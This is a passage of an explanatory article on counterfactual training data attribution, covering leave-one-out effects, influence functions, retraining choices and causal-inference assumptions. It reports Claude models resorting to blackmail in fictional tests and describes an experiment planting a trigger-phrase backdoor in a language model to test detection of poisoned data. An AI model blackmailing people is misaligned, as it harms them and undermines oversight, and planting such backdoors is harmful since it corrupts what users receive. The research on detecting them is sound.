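# Counterfactual data attribution in neural networks: what it measures and how it fails

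## What it means to say that training data caused a model's behaviour

Training data attribution assigns training examples a share in, or an effect on, what the trained model does. Counterfactual attribution compares the actual model with the one that the same training would have produced if some examples had been absent or had been given more or less weight. Statisticians were already making this comparison for linear regression in the 1970s. It is harder for neural networks, because training them takes a lot of computation and two runs on identical data can produce different models.

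Claims that call for such a comparison are common. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) discussed why some of Anthropic's Claude models had resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios. They wrote that the model "most likely learned" its expectations of how AIs behave from science fiction. This is a plausible guess about a cause, but testing it directly would require training the model again without the science fiction and seeing whether blackmail became rarer.

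### How training works

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on one example. For a model that predicts a quantity, the loss might be the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training set small.

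The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step downhill, computes the slopes again at the new position, and repeats. Going through the whole training set for every step would be slow, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a small random portion of the data, a mini-batch. In its plainest form one step is

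$$\theta_{t} = \theta_{t-1} - \frac{\eta}{|b|}\sum_{z \in b} \nabla L(z;\theta_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the parameters, b for the mini-batch, |b| for the number of examples in it, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The parameters usually start at random values, and random shuffling determines which examples share a mini-batch and the order of the batches. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices. A training run is one execution of training, with its own starting parameters, data order and hardware rounding.

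Attribution has to compare whole models because nobody can read an example's effect off the finished parameters. Each training step averages the gradients of a whole batch, computed at parameters that all the earlier batches helped to set. An early example therefore changes the steps that later examples produce, and no parameter reflects only one example.

### The leave-one-out effect

The simplest comparison removes one example. Let D be the training set, zᵢ one example in it, and B the behaviour measure: the single number whose change someone wants to attribute, such as the loss on one test input or the score of one answer. The leave-one-out effect of zᵢ is

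$$\Delta_i = B(\theta_{D \setminus z_i}) - B(\theta_{D})$$

where θ with subscript D stands for the parameters after training on everything, and θ with subscript D∖zᵢ for the parameters after training on everything except zᵢ. A negative effect means that the measure falls when the example goes, so the example had been holding it up. If B is a loss, where lower is better, a positive effect means that the example was helping. Signs vary between authors. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, call the helpful examples proponents and the harmful ones opponents.

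The definition turns an old idea about causation into something a computer can calculate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), such theories hold that saying one event caused another means, roughly, that the second would not have happened without the first. Koh and Liang (2017) brought this question into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, where they asked what would happen "if we did not have this training point". Decades of philosophical debate have cast doubt on any simple version of the idea, and redundancy is one well-known problem. If a training set contains two copies of a document and either would be enough to teach the model a fact, removing one copy changes nothing, so the leave-one-out effect of each is zero.

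Removal and retraining still became the reference definition, mostly for practical reasons. The procedure requires only the ability to train a model and measure it, so it works for decision trees as well as neural networks and needs no assumptions about the shape of the loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace it to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work on regression, where it was called case deletion diagnostics, and point out that a layperson can understand it. Many later methods that need less computation are meant to estimate the same quantity, so retraining is the natural way to check them. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes the change in test loss after removal as a natural "ground-truth" attribution. However, measuring the effect of each of n training examples takes n retrainings, which Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence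 Functions*, call computationally prohibitive for large datasets.

### A case with one exact answer

Take a model with a single parameter θ, which it offers as its prediction for every case. The training set is the three numbers 2, 4 and 12, and the loss is squared error. The average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left[(2-\theta)^2 + (4-\theta)^2 + (12-\theta)^2\right]$$

and its slope works out as 2(θ − 6). The slope is zero only at θ = 6, the mean of the three numbers. Without the 12, the slope becomes 2(θ − 3) and the minimum moves to 3. If the behaviour measure is the prediction itself, the leave-one-out effect of the 12 is 3 − 6 = −3, exactly.

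There is one answer because the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum, and every run reaches it. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent on the full data reduces the distance to 6 by a fifth, so runs that start at 0 and 1,000 both end at 6. Mini-batches would add some noise, which fades if the learning rate shrinks suitably during training. The seed doesn't affect the end point, so the definition refers to only one retrained model.

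The other two numbers have effects as well:

| Number removed | Prediction after retraining | Effect on the prediction | Squared error on the removed number, before and after | Effect on that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | +2 | 16, then 36 | +20 |
| 4 | 7 | +1 | 4, then 9 | +5 |
| 12 | 3 | −3 | 36, then 81 | +45 |

Even in this small case, the answer depends on the behaviour measure. Removing the 12 raises the squared error on a test value of 5 from 1 to 4, so the 12 was helping, but lowers the error on a test value of 3 from 9 to 0, so there it was doing harm. Effects are also not additive. Removing the 2 and the 4 together raises the prediction by 6, to 12, although their separate effects sum to +3. An influence function, which estimates the effect from slope and curvature at θ = 6 without retraining, gives −2 for the 12, while the true effect is −3.

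The loss of a larger model can also have exactly one minimum. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used such a model in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* because they wanted exact effects to compare methods against. It was a regularised logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

### What people use attribution for

The last column of the table measures how each number affects the model's error on that same number, and the outlier stands out at +45. This kind of measurement is often used to find mislabelled data. Neural networks can fit a wrong label by memorising it, which means that the model gets the example right only because it was in the training set. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore describe memorisation as the influence of an example on itself. Researchers study this influence for its own sake, and engineers use it to find suspect examples, which they relabel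 or delete before retraining.

An attacker might deliberately poison the training data, such as by planting examples that make a spam filter reject every email from a competitor. The attack fails unless the planted examples are influential, so a defender can look for test inputs on which a handful of training examples have an exceptionally large effect.

Developers of language models have further uses for data attribution. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, tests them on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and finding the training examples behind a factual statement. It also lists data valuation, which measures data's worth by what it contributes to the model. A wrong answer perhaps does the most damage when developers are tracing an unwanted behaviour to its source, as in the blackmail case, because they will change their training data based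 on that answer.

A single example is too small a unit for most of these purposes. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that in large models trained on large datasets, only unusual cases depend heavily on one example, and most predictions rest on many examples together. The definition also applies to a group of examples, whose effect is the difference in the model's behaviour when it is retrained without them.

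### What changes in a deep network

The three-number model had one minimum, reached it, and ended there whatever the seed. A deep network has none of these properties.

A deep network's loss has many minima, so the parameters that training finds can depend on where it starts. To see this in the example, suppose the model predicts θ² instead of θ. Now θ = 2.45 and θ = −2.45 fit the data equally well, and the sign of the starting value decides which of them training finds. Without the 12, the two best values are 1.73 and −1.73. If the original run and the retraining run both start on the positive side, θ changes by −0.72. If the original run starts on the positive side and the retraining run on the negative side, θ changes by −4.18. The prediction goes from 6 to 3 in both cases, which is a good reason to attribute behaviour rather than parameters. In deep networks, however, predictions can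 also depend on which minimum training finds, since two sets of parameters that fit the training data about equally well can give different answers on new inputs.

Training also tends to stop before it reaches a minimum of the loss. Koh and Liang derived their method for parameters that minimise the loss exactly, and then had to account for early stopping. When training stops early, the final parameters depend on the path it took, including the order of the data and the number of steps. An example's effect can therefore depend on when it appeared as well as what it contained.

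Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that the random seed alone can significantly affect an example's influence. The difference between one run with the example and one without it combines the effect of the data with run-to-run noise, the variation between runs on identical data. Li and colleagues account for this by defining influence as an average over the randomness. This average is well defined, but the difference between a single pair of runs may be far from it.

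### From a claim to a test

Three investigations from 2026 show how far the evidence for a causal claim about training data can vary.

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to explain serious misbehaviour, including blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that one model, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in some tests. Their evidence on science fiction came from adding data. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of new stories in which an AI behaves well, and it misbehaved significantly less often than a model trained without them. A larger set, which also included documents about the principles Claude should follow, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. This is a valid comparison of training with and without the new data, but it leaves open whether the science fiction already in the training data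 caused the misbehaviour, because new stories can reduce a behaviour that the old ones didn't cause.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had begun to mention goblins far too often. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The reward signal that trained this personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, and a search found many more examples in text reused for later fine-tuning. The reward and the reused text probably explain the habit, but this evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI could test that by retraining with only one of the two removed.

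Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did retrain. They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary web text and one on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the main training data. The filter also removed negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings, and the team replaced the lost text by repeating documents that remained. On questions offering one aligned and one misaligned action, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set of questions, the figures were 40% and 22%. This experiment is much closer to the definition than the other two, and it makes the general worry behind the science-fiction claim more credible. Still, each run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, and the team did not have the compute to repeat the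 runs with other seeds. Their error bars cover only changes in the wording of the prompts, so it is unknown how much of the 14-point gap another seed would have reproduced.

To support the science-fiction claim to this standard or a higher one, a researcher would first have to decide which documents count as science fiction, what replaces them in the training set, and which number measures the tendency to blackmail. They would then need to state what must be true for a difference between two models to be the effect of those documents, choose removals they have enough compute to test, and repeat the runs often enough to distinguish the effect from noise. Full retraining may be infeasible for a model as large as Claude. In that case, they would need an approximation and some evidence from models they can retrain that it is reliable.

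## Stating the counterfactual question precisely

After deciding which documents count as science fiction, what replaces them and how to score blackmail, a researcher still has to choose how to produce a model from the altered data. They could train from scratch, continue training the finished model, or repeat the original run step by step without the documents. These methods can produce different models, so the effect of the science fiction can differ too, even if the researcher calculates it exactly each time.

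Li and colleagues put the choices into one definition. Their influence specification S has three parts: a behaviour measure B, an intervention P on a training example (such as removing it or doubling its weight), and a training process T that turns the intervention into a new model. The influence of example k is

$$\text{Influence}_S(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[B(\theta'_k) - B(\theta_D)\right]$$

where θ′ with subscript k stands for the counterfactual model's parameters, θ with subscript D again for the actual model's, and 𝔼 for an average over any randomness in training or evaluation. The query is the input on which B measures the behaviour. The leave-one-out effect is the case in which P removes the example and T retrains.

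Suppose T retrains with fresh seeds, while θ_D is a single existing model. If that model resorts to blackmail more often than most models trained on the same data, removing almost any example will seem to reduce blackmail. Every effect shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of examples stays the same, but the sizes are wrong and the signs may be too. An estimate of the average effect should therefore also average over training runs on the full data.

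### Different questions and inaccurate answers

Attribution methods often rank the same examples differently, and Li and colleagues distinguish two reasons. The first is specification mismatch, where two methods estimate different quantities and may both be right. The second is approximation error, where a method inaccurately estimates the quantity it is meant to estimate. If two methods share a specification and still disagree, at least one is inaccurate, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

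For the model trained on 2, 4 and 12, the influence function gives −2 for the 12, while deleting the 12 changes the prediction by −3. The −2 is exactly the rate at which the prediction changes when the 12 loses a little weight, but it is off by a third as an estimate of deletion. This distinction helps someone who wants to improve a method, but a user who wanted to know the effect of deletion still has the wrong number.

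To measure the effect of the specification alone, Li and colleagues used their FashionMNIST model, whose loss has a single minimum. They trained each run on 20,000 images and ranked 1,000 of these by influence on each of 1,000 queries. They then changed one part of the specification at a time. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, and the share of the top 5% that the two rankings have in common.

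| Part changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Shared in top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 93% |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 79% |
| Intervention | Removal and a very slight increase in weight | 0.980 | 94% |
| Intervention | Removal and an increase 10,000 times larger | 0.771 | 59% |
| Process | One training step and five steps | 0.957 | 91% |
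| Process | One training step and re-optimisation after a slight reweighting | 0.043 | 38% |

A logit is the raw score a model gives a class before converting the scores into probabilities. The hard margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. A τ of 0.408 means that the loss and the logit order about 70% of example pairs the same way. The lowest figure looks worse than it is for someone who reads only the top of the list, because these rankings share 38% of their top examples, while two random rankings would share about 5%.

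The loss and the soft margin agree perfectly because one is a strictly monotonic transformation of the other. Li and colleagues prove that such a transformation never alters the exact ranking. However, their proof compares one counterfactual model per example, and the result can fail for averages over seeds. Suppose that removing example X leaves the behaviour measure at 0 for half the seeds and at 10 for the other half, while removing example Y always leaves it at 4. X has the higher average, 5 against 4. Taking square roots, also a monotonic transformation, gives Y the higher average, 2 against about 1.6.

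Li and colleagues kept the specification fixed, compared linear estimates with exact values, and found approximation error. For behaviour measures that are not linear in the parameters, such as the loss, the rankings agreed less as the training step grew. Agreement also fell for the re-optimisation estimates as the change in weight grew.

### Choosing what to measure

The behaviour of interest is often binary, such as whether the model gives the wrong answer. Gradient-based methods need a number that changes smoothly with the parameters, so their users choose a surrogate, usually the loss. Li and colleagues tested whether this choice affects how well the methods find bad training data.

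In one test, they trained an image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, a fifth of them mislabelled. They then ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to harm performance on 5,000 pictures with trusted labels. Their main score was average precision, which is 1 if every mislabelled example ranks above every correctly labelled one and about 0.2 here for a random order. TracIn sums the match between an example's gradient and the behaviour's gradient over saved copies of the model. Its score rose from 0.349 with the loss as the behaviour to 0.602 with the logit of the right class. An influence function's score fell from 0.535 with the loss to 0.421 with the logit, and was highest with the hard margin, at 0.587.

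Removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked worst and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when TracIn used the logit and by 1.1 points when it used the loss. These gains are probably less precise than they look. Removing a random 1% of the data lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, while removing a random 10% lowered it by only 1.7, which is hard to explain as an effect of the data.

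The second test used a language model, Qwen3-8B, and a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 5,000 science questions with explanations and answers. In 500 of these, the prompt contained a trigger phrase in an activating context, and the answer was wrong. Another 500 contained the trigger in a harmless context and kept their correct answers. The fine-tuned model gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of questions with the trigger in the activating context. Its accuracy was about 94% on questions without the trigger or with the trigger in the harmless context.

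TracIn's average precision in finding the 500 poisoned examples was 0.481 when the behaviour measure was the loss over the whole response, and 0.872 when it was the logit of the planted answer. A random order scored 0.105. The whole-response loss probably did worse because the poisoned responses kept their original explanations and differed only in the final answer, so most of the words averaged into that loss had nothing to do with the backdoor. With the loss over the explanation alone, TracIn did no better than chance.

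A related test on the same model makes dilution more plausible. When Li and colleagues corrupted answers, measures based on the answer scored between 0.64 and 0.94, while the explanation loss scored 0.11 to 0.13. When they swapped in explanations from other questions, the explanation loss scored higher. Simple gradient similarity, for example, scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin.

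A good surrogate doesn't make every method work, though. Three other gradient-based methods scored at most 0.221 on the Qwen backdoor, whichever measure they used. The query also has to match the behaviour. When the query lacked the trigger, or the measured answer was the correct one, no combination of gradient-based method and surrogate scored above 0.309.

To measure the effects of the planted examples as well as find them, Li and colleagues removed the 500 top-ranked examples and retrained. With TracIn and the answer logit, the attack's success rate fell from 81% to 5%, the same as after removing exactly the poisoned examples. With the response loss, it fell to 56% on average and varied widely between seeds. With the answer margin, the top 500 included only three quarters of the poisoned examples, but removing those 500 also brought the rate down to 5%, so the roughly 125 poisoned examples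 that remained were too few to sustain the backdoor. Many of the 500 poisoned examples may have had almost no leave-one-out effect, although together they caused the behaviour.

### Removing, reweighting and rewriting

Removing an example sets its weight to zero, while reweighting reduces it partway or increases it. Rewriting replaces the example's content, which the other two leave unchanged.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these interventions on the same examples. They fine-tuned four open-weight models with one to seven billion parameters on pairs of instructions and responses. The behaviour they studied was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used influence functions to rank the training examples by their estimated effect on abstention, from most strengthening to most weakening, and chose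 2.5% of the data from each end. Then they deleted the chosen examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and replaced the responses with ones that either abstained or answered. Every run used the same base model and data order as its baseline, and randomly selected examples served as controls.

Deleting and doubling examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the examples moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and by considerably more than rewriting random examples did.

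Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison for refusal of harmful requests in the seven-billion-parameter model. On one set of harmful jailbreak prompts, where a higher score is safer, the baseline scored 0.792. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal lowered the score slightly, to 0.784, and so did doubling their weight, to 0.779. Rewriting them as refusals raised it to 0.880, while rewriting random examples gave 0.795. Rewriting them to comply lowered it to 0.334, but random examples gave nearly the same result, 0.346. The selection mattered more on another benchmark, HarmBench, where the score fell from 0.841 to 0.416 with the selected examples and to 0.631 with random ones. Rewriting the selected examples as refusals also made the model refuse more harmless requests, lowering its score on XSTest, which checks for this, from 0.516 to 0.252.

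These results don't show that the original responses caused the behaviour. Rewriting removes one response and adds another, and the new one can have a large effect even if the old one had none. The weak effects of deletion suggest that the old responses mattered little, at least at this scale. Luo and colleagues are careful to use influence only to decide where to rewrite. Their experiment is good evidence about how to change the next model, but much weaker evidence about why the existing one behaves as it does. Similarly, the finding that new stories made Claude misbehave less is weak evidence about why it misbehaved before.

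Removing documents also requires deciding what, if anything, replaces them. Tice and colleagues repeated other documents in place of the ones they filtered out, so they measured the effect of replacing text about AI with more of the remaining text. Training for fewer steps would avoid the repetition, but the two models would then differ in how much training they received.

### From altered data to a new model

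Suppose a model has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and two training examples. Example A has the loss (θ₁ − 1)² and example B has the loss (θ₂ − 1)². The behaviour measure is θ₂. Training on both examples from (0, 0) reaches (1, 1). Without B, the loss doesn't depend on θ₂, so θ₂ stays at its starting value. A cold start retrains from (0, 0) and ends at (1, 0). A warm start continues from the trained parameters and stays at (1, 1), because A's loss is already zero there. Removing B therefore changes θ₂ by −1 with a cold start and by 0 with a warm start.

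Both answers are correct. The model needed B to learn the value θ₂ = 1 but doesn't need B to keep it.

The two starts can differ because A alone leaves a line of equally good solutions, with θ₁ = 1 and any value of θ₂. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) gives the same explanation for networks with more parameters than training examples. A penalty on large parameters can remove the ambiguity. If the loss includes 0.01(θ₁² + θ₂²), the only minimum without B has θ₂ = 0, and a warm start eventually reaches it. But with a learning rate of 0.1, halving θ₂ takes about 350 steps, so the answer also depends on how long the warm start runs.

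Bae and colleagues compared influence-function estimates with cold-start and warm-start retraining in five networks trained on handwritten digits, deleting 20 random examples one at a time. The correlation between estimated and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 for cold starts and from −0.28 to 0.51 for warm starts. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 for a modified objective that cancels the example's contribution while penalising changes to the parameters and to the model's other predictions. Twenty deletions give only a rough estimate of each correlation, but the difference is large. They also split the gap between the estimates and cold-start retraining into five parts. Most of the gap came from three differences in what is being estimated: starting warm, staying close to the old parameters, and treating a model that had stopped training early as if it had finished. The other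 two parts, which are errors in the calculation, contributed much less.

Early stopping also creates a problem for warm starts. If training stopped before the loss reached a minimum, continuing it changes the model whether or not the example is included. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, correct for this by continuing training from the final parameters both with and without the example, subtracting one result from the other, and averaging over random data orders. They propose this as the standard for people who have only the finished model, such as those who downloaded it. They describe the result as the model's sensitivity to the example, because the method can't recover what the example contributed during the original training.

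Something similar may explain an odd result in a smaller check by Li and colleagues. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, they compared removing an example with increasing its weight, re-optimising locally each time, and flipped the sign of one effect so that the two should match. The signs matched only 5% to 11% of the time, when chance would give about half. This would happen if the extra optimisation improved the network in both cases, because flipping one sign would make the shared improvement look like a disagreement.

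A same-seed counterfactual repeats the original training run from the start, with the same initial parameters and data order. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) defines it by keeping the example in its batch but giving it a weight of zero. If someone instead deletes the example from the list and reuses the seed, the shuffling will generally put the remaining examples in a different order, and the comparison will also include the effect of that reordering.

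Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, formalise a narrower intervention on a run, which they credit to Hara and colleagues (2019). The intervention removes the example from a single training step and leaves every other step's data unchanged. If the model sees each document only once, as large language models often do, this is the same as removing the document from the run. With repeated passes, the two can have very different effects. Suppose that in the two-parameter model each step on B halves the distance between θ₂ and 1. After ten passes, θ₂ is 0.999. Skipping B once leaves it at 0.998, and skipping it every time leaves it at 0.

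All of these processes treat the rest of the training data as given. That assumption fails in reinforcement learning, and whenever else the model produces some of its own later training data. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two counterfactuals for this case. Replay changes the weight of one interaction and trains on the same later data that the original model produced. Recollection keeps history fixed up to that interaction and then lets the altered model produce new data. Rege gives an example in which the two effects have opposite signs, and proves that the replay effects, even for every possible continuation, do not in general determine the recollection effect.

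This would matter for OpenAI's goblins. Some of the text OpenAI reused for fine-tuning came from models that already mentioned goblins. Removing the reward for goblins but training on the same text would leave many mentions of goblins in the data, though a model that had never received the reward would presumably have written fewer.

### This model or the training procedure

Suppose that θ₂ now starts at 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the seed. Training on both examples still ends at θ₂ = 1. Without B, θ₂ keeps its starting value, so removing B has an effect of −0.5 in runs that start at 0.5 and −1.5 in runs that start at −0.5. The average effect is −1, which differs from the effect in every individual run.

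Ilyas and Engstrom make this distinction general. Let f be the behaviour that training on some dataset produces, and f̂ a prediction of it from the data alone. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f - f)^2\right] = (\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2 + \text{Var}(f)$$

The variance of f comes from the randomness of training, so no attribution to data can reduce it, and the best possible prediction is the average behaviour of the training procedure. Fixing the starting parameters, the data order and everything else that varies makes the variance zero, which makes it possible in principle to predict what this particular model would have done. Averaging such predictions over many seeds gives the effect for the procedure, but the average doesn't give the effect for any one model, as the −1 above shows.

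Which of these someone needs depends on how they will use the answer. A developer choosing data for the next model needs the average, because nobody knows in advance how the randomness in that training run will turn out. Someone setting a general policy on filtering or paying for data needs the average for the same reason. If the developer also worries about rare bad runs, the average may hide them. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes changes in the whole distribution of outcomes.

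An investigation of a released model's behaviour is about that specific model. A copyright dispute may be too, if the claim is that a particular product relied on a particular book. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) objects to retraining-based scores because they are the same for every model that the training procedure could have produced. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) similarly notes that averaging over runs measures how much an architecture tends to memorise a text, which may differ from how much a specific model has memorised it.

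However, an example's effect on one model can be specific to that training run. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures are not smooth, meaning that small changes in an example's weight can change the outcome erratically. The same-seed effect still exists in such a procedure, but it may be of little use for predicting the example's effect in any other run. The science-fiction claim could therefore correctly explain why Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and still be a poor reason to remove science fiction from the training data of later models.

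## The causal assumptions behind an attribution

There is no version of Claude Opus 4 that never trained on science fiction, so anyone who wants to compare the real model with one has to infer its behaviour from other training runs, other documents or a calculation. Each kind of inference is valid only under certain assumptions, most of which statisticians worked out for medicine and the social sciences.

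### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Their usual framework is potential outcomes. A unit is whatever receives a treatment, such as a patient. Unit i has two potential outcomes: Yᵢ(1) is what happens with the treatment and Yᵢ(0) is what happens without it. The causal effect on the unit is

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

If the unit is a training example and the treatment is its inclusion in the training set, the causal effect is the leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, describes a table that lists both outcomes for every unit. Such a table would show every causal effect, but an experimenter sees only one of the two outcomes for each unit. For this reason, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat causal inference as a missing data problem.

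An earlier observation of the same unit doesn't supply the missing outcome. Ding gives the example of someone whose headache persisted without aspirin and who now takes an aspirin and feels better. The headache might have gone away this time without the aspirin. Similarly, a model that predicts a document better after training on it might have improved anyway, because it also trained on other documents between the two measurements.

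Researchers who recorded every random choice in a training run can repeat it, which they can't do with a patient. The same-seed counterfactual therefore gives both outcomes, with and without the treatment, for a single unit. When repeating the run takes too much compute, researchers usually estimate an average effect instead of individual ones, by comparing a group of units that received the treatment with a group that didn't.

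### Runs or documents as units

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, start from whole training runs. Their treatment is a change to the training recipe ψ, which covers the data, the architecture, the seeds and the hyperparameters, meaning settings such as the learning rate that developers choose. The effect of a change a on an outcome y is

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi]$$

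where ∅ stands for the unchanged recipe. The treatment can also be larger than a set of documents. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) uses the same framework to ask what an entire stage of training contributed to a model.

Using runs as units requires a full training run for each observation, while using documents as units provides thousands of observations from one run, so researchers who study large models often choose documents. But this only works if each document has an outcome of its own, such as the model's loss on that document. Memorisation, an example's influence on itself, has a value for each document, but a tendency to blackmail is one number for the whole model. Researchers would therefore have to test the science-fiction claim with runs as units, however many stories the training set contains.

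Separate runs share no parameters, so one normally doesn't affect another, but documents in the same run all change the same parameters. The outcome for document i can therefore depend on which documents are included, and *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) accordingly defines each potential outcome as a function of all units' treatments, Yᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ). With 20 documents, each document has 2²⁰ potential outcomes, or just over a million, instead of two.

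### One version of removal

Writing Yᵢ(0) assumes there is only one way to be untreated. Ding calls this assumption consistency and gives smoking as a case where it can fail, since the effect on lung cancer may depend on the type of cigarette. "Removing an example" is similarly ambiguous unless we specify what happens to the rest of its batch.

Take a batch of four examples and a model with one parameter, and let the gradients be 2, 2, 2 and 10. Their average, which sets the size of the training step, is 4. Now remove the example with gradient 10:

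| What happens to the batch | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| It shrinks to three examples | 2 |
| The example stays but gets a weight of zero, and the sum is still divided by four | 1.5 |
| Another example, with gradient 6, takes the empty place | 3 |

The version of a large removal also depends on whether other documents fill the gap, as in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Adding data raises the same problem. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replaced some of the original texts with experimental ones, so they measured the effect of the new text relative to the text it displaced.

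Researchers can test whether the version of removal matters by carrying out the removal in two ways. If the results differ by more than run-to-run noise, removal has no single effect, and researchers have to specify the version when they make a claim about its effect.

Sometimes one version is a poor substitute for the other. Privacy researchers often fine-tune a finished model on a text several times, because this takes much less computation than including the text once in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. König and colleagues point out that repetition strengthens memorisation, while models tend to forget text that appeared once, early in pretraining. Fine-tuning experiments therefore tend to overestimate how much private information pretraining leaks.

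### No interference

Interference occurs when one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome. A vaccine trial has this problem if vaccinating some people also protects their neighbours. A training set has the same problem if it contains nearly identical stories from two newspapers, because the effect of removing one story depends on whether the other is still there.

Bordt and Pawelczyk developed a test for interference between groups of documents. They ran ten experiments in the same training run, using language models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Together, the experiments altered 1.8% of the training data. One added facts about fictional entities, and another added the answers to benchmark questions. They call experiments independent if each one's outcome has the same distribution regardless of which others are present.

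To test this, they continued training a partly trained model for a few steps, with one experiment's data making up about 1% of the total, and then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment, and none had a significant effect on another's outcome. The same procedure did detect interference between benchmarks, where they expected it. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points.

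The benchmark result makes it more convincing that the experiments did not interfere with one another. But the test uses only brief extra training, so it could miss interference that builds up over a full run, and it was unsuitable for one of the ten experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk also advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviours, as is usually the case in attribution. If science fiction taught Claude to expect misbehaviour from AIs, many stories probably taught similar things, and the effect of each would depend on which others were in the training data.

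Even separate runs can interfere if a model from one run writes training data for another, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

### No confounding, and overlap

Comparing included documents with excluded ones also requires that inclusion is independent of the potential outcomes. Ding illustrates this with 500 simulated patients, whom a treatment harms by about 0.5 on average. If a doctor treats only the patients who will benefit, treated patients do better than untreated ones by 2.17. If the doctor decides by coin flip instead, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect.

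People who assemble training data filter for quality, remove duplicates and stop collecting at some date, so the documents they leave out differ from the ones they keep. If those differences also affect the outcome, they confound any comparison between the two groups.

Comparisons between finished models have the same problem. König and colleagues give the example that newer models need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures might explain this, but over the same period developers also chose training data that resembled the benchmarks more closely. Similarly, comparing different companies' models by how much science fiction they had trained on would not separate the effect of the science fiction from the effects of everything else the companies did differently.

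One check for confounding is to train a classifier to tell included documents from excluded ones using only their text. If it beats chance, the groups differ, although the difference may be irrelevant to the outcome. Another check is to measure the outcome in a comparable model trained on neither group. A gap between the groups in that model can't be an effect of inclusion. The groups may still differ in ways that both checks miss, so passing them doesn't rule out confounding.

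If researchers know what the confounders are, they can compare only documents that are alike in those respects. This requires overlap, which means that every kind of document must have had some chance of being included and some chance of being left out. A cutoff date breaks this assumption. If a developer included everything from before 2025 and nothing from after, no included document has the same date as an excluded one, so researchers can't adjust for the date. A common sign of poor overlap is that a classifier trained to predict inclusion gives many documents a probability close to 0 or 1. Adjusting for more features makes hidden confounding less likely but overlap harder to achieve, because each combination of features then has to occur among both included and excluded documents.

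A sharp cutoff can occasionally help, though. König and colleagues describe a study of tokenisation (splitting text into pieces) that compared word pieces just above and just below the frequency needed to enter a model's vocabulary. The cutoff was arbitrary, so pieces close to it on either side were comparable. The same design should work for documents that narrowly passed or failed a quality filter with a numerical threshold, but we would learn little from it about documents far from the threshold.

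### Everything else held fixed

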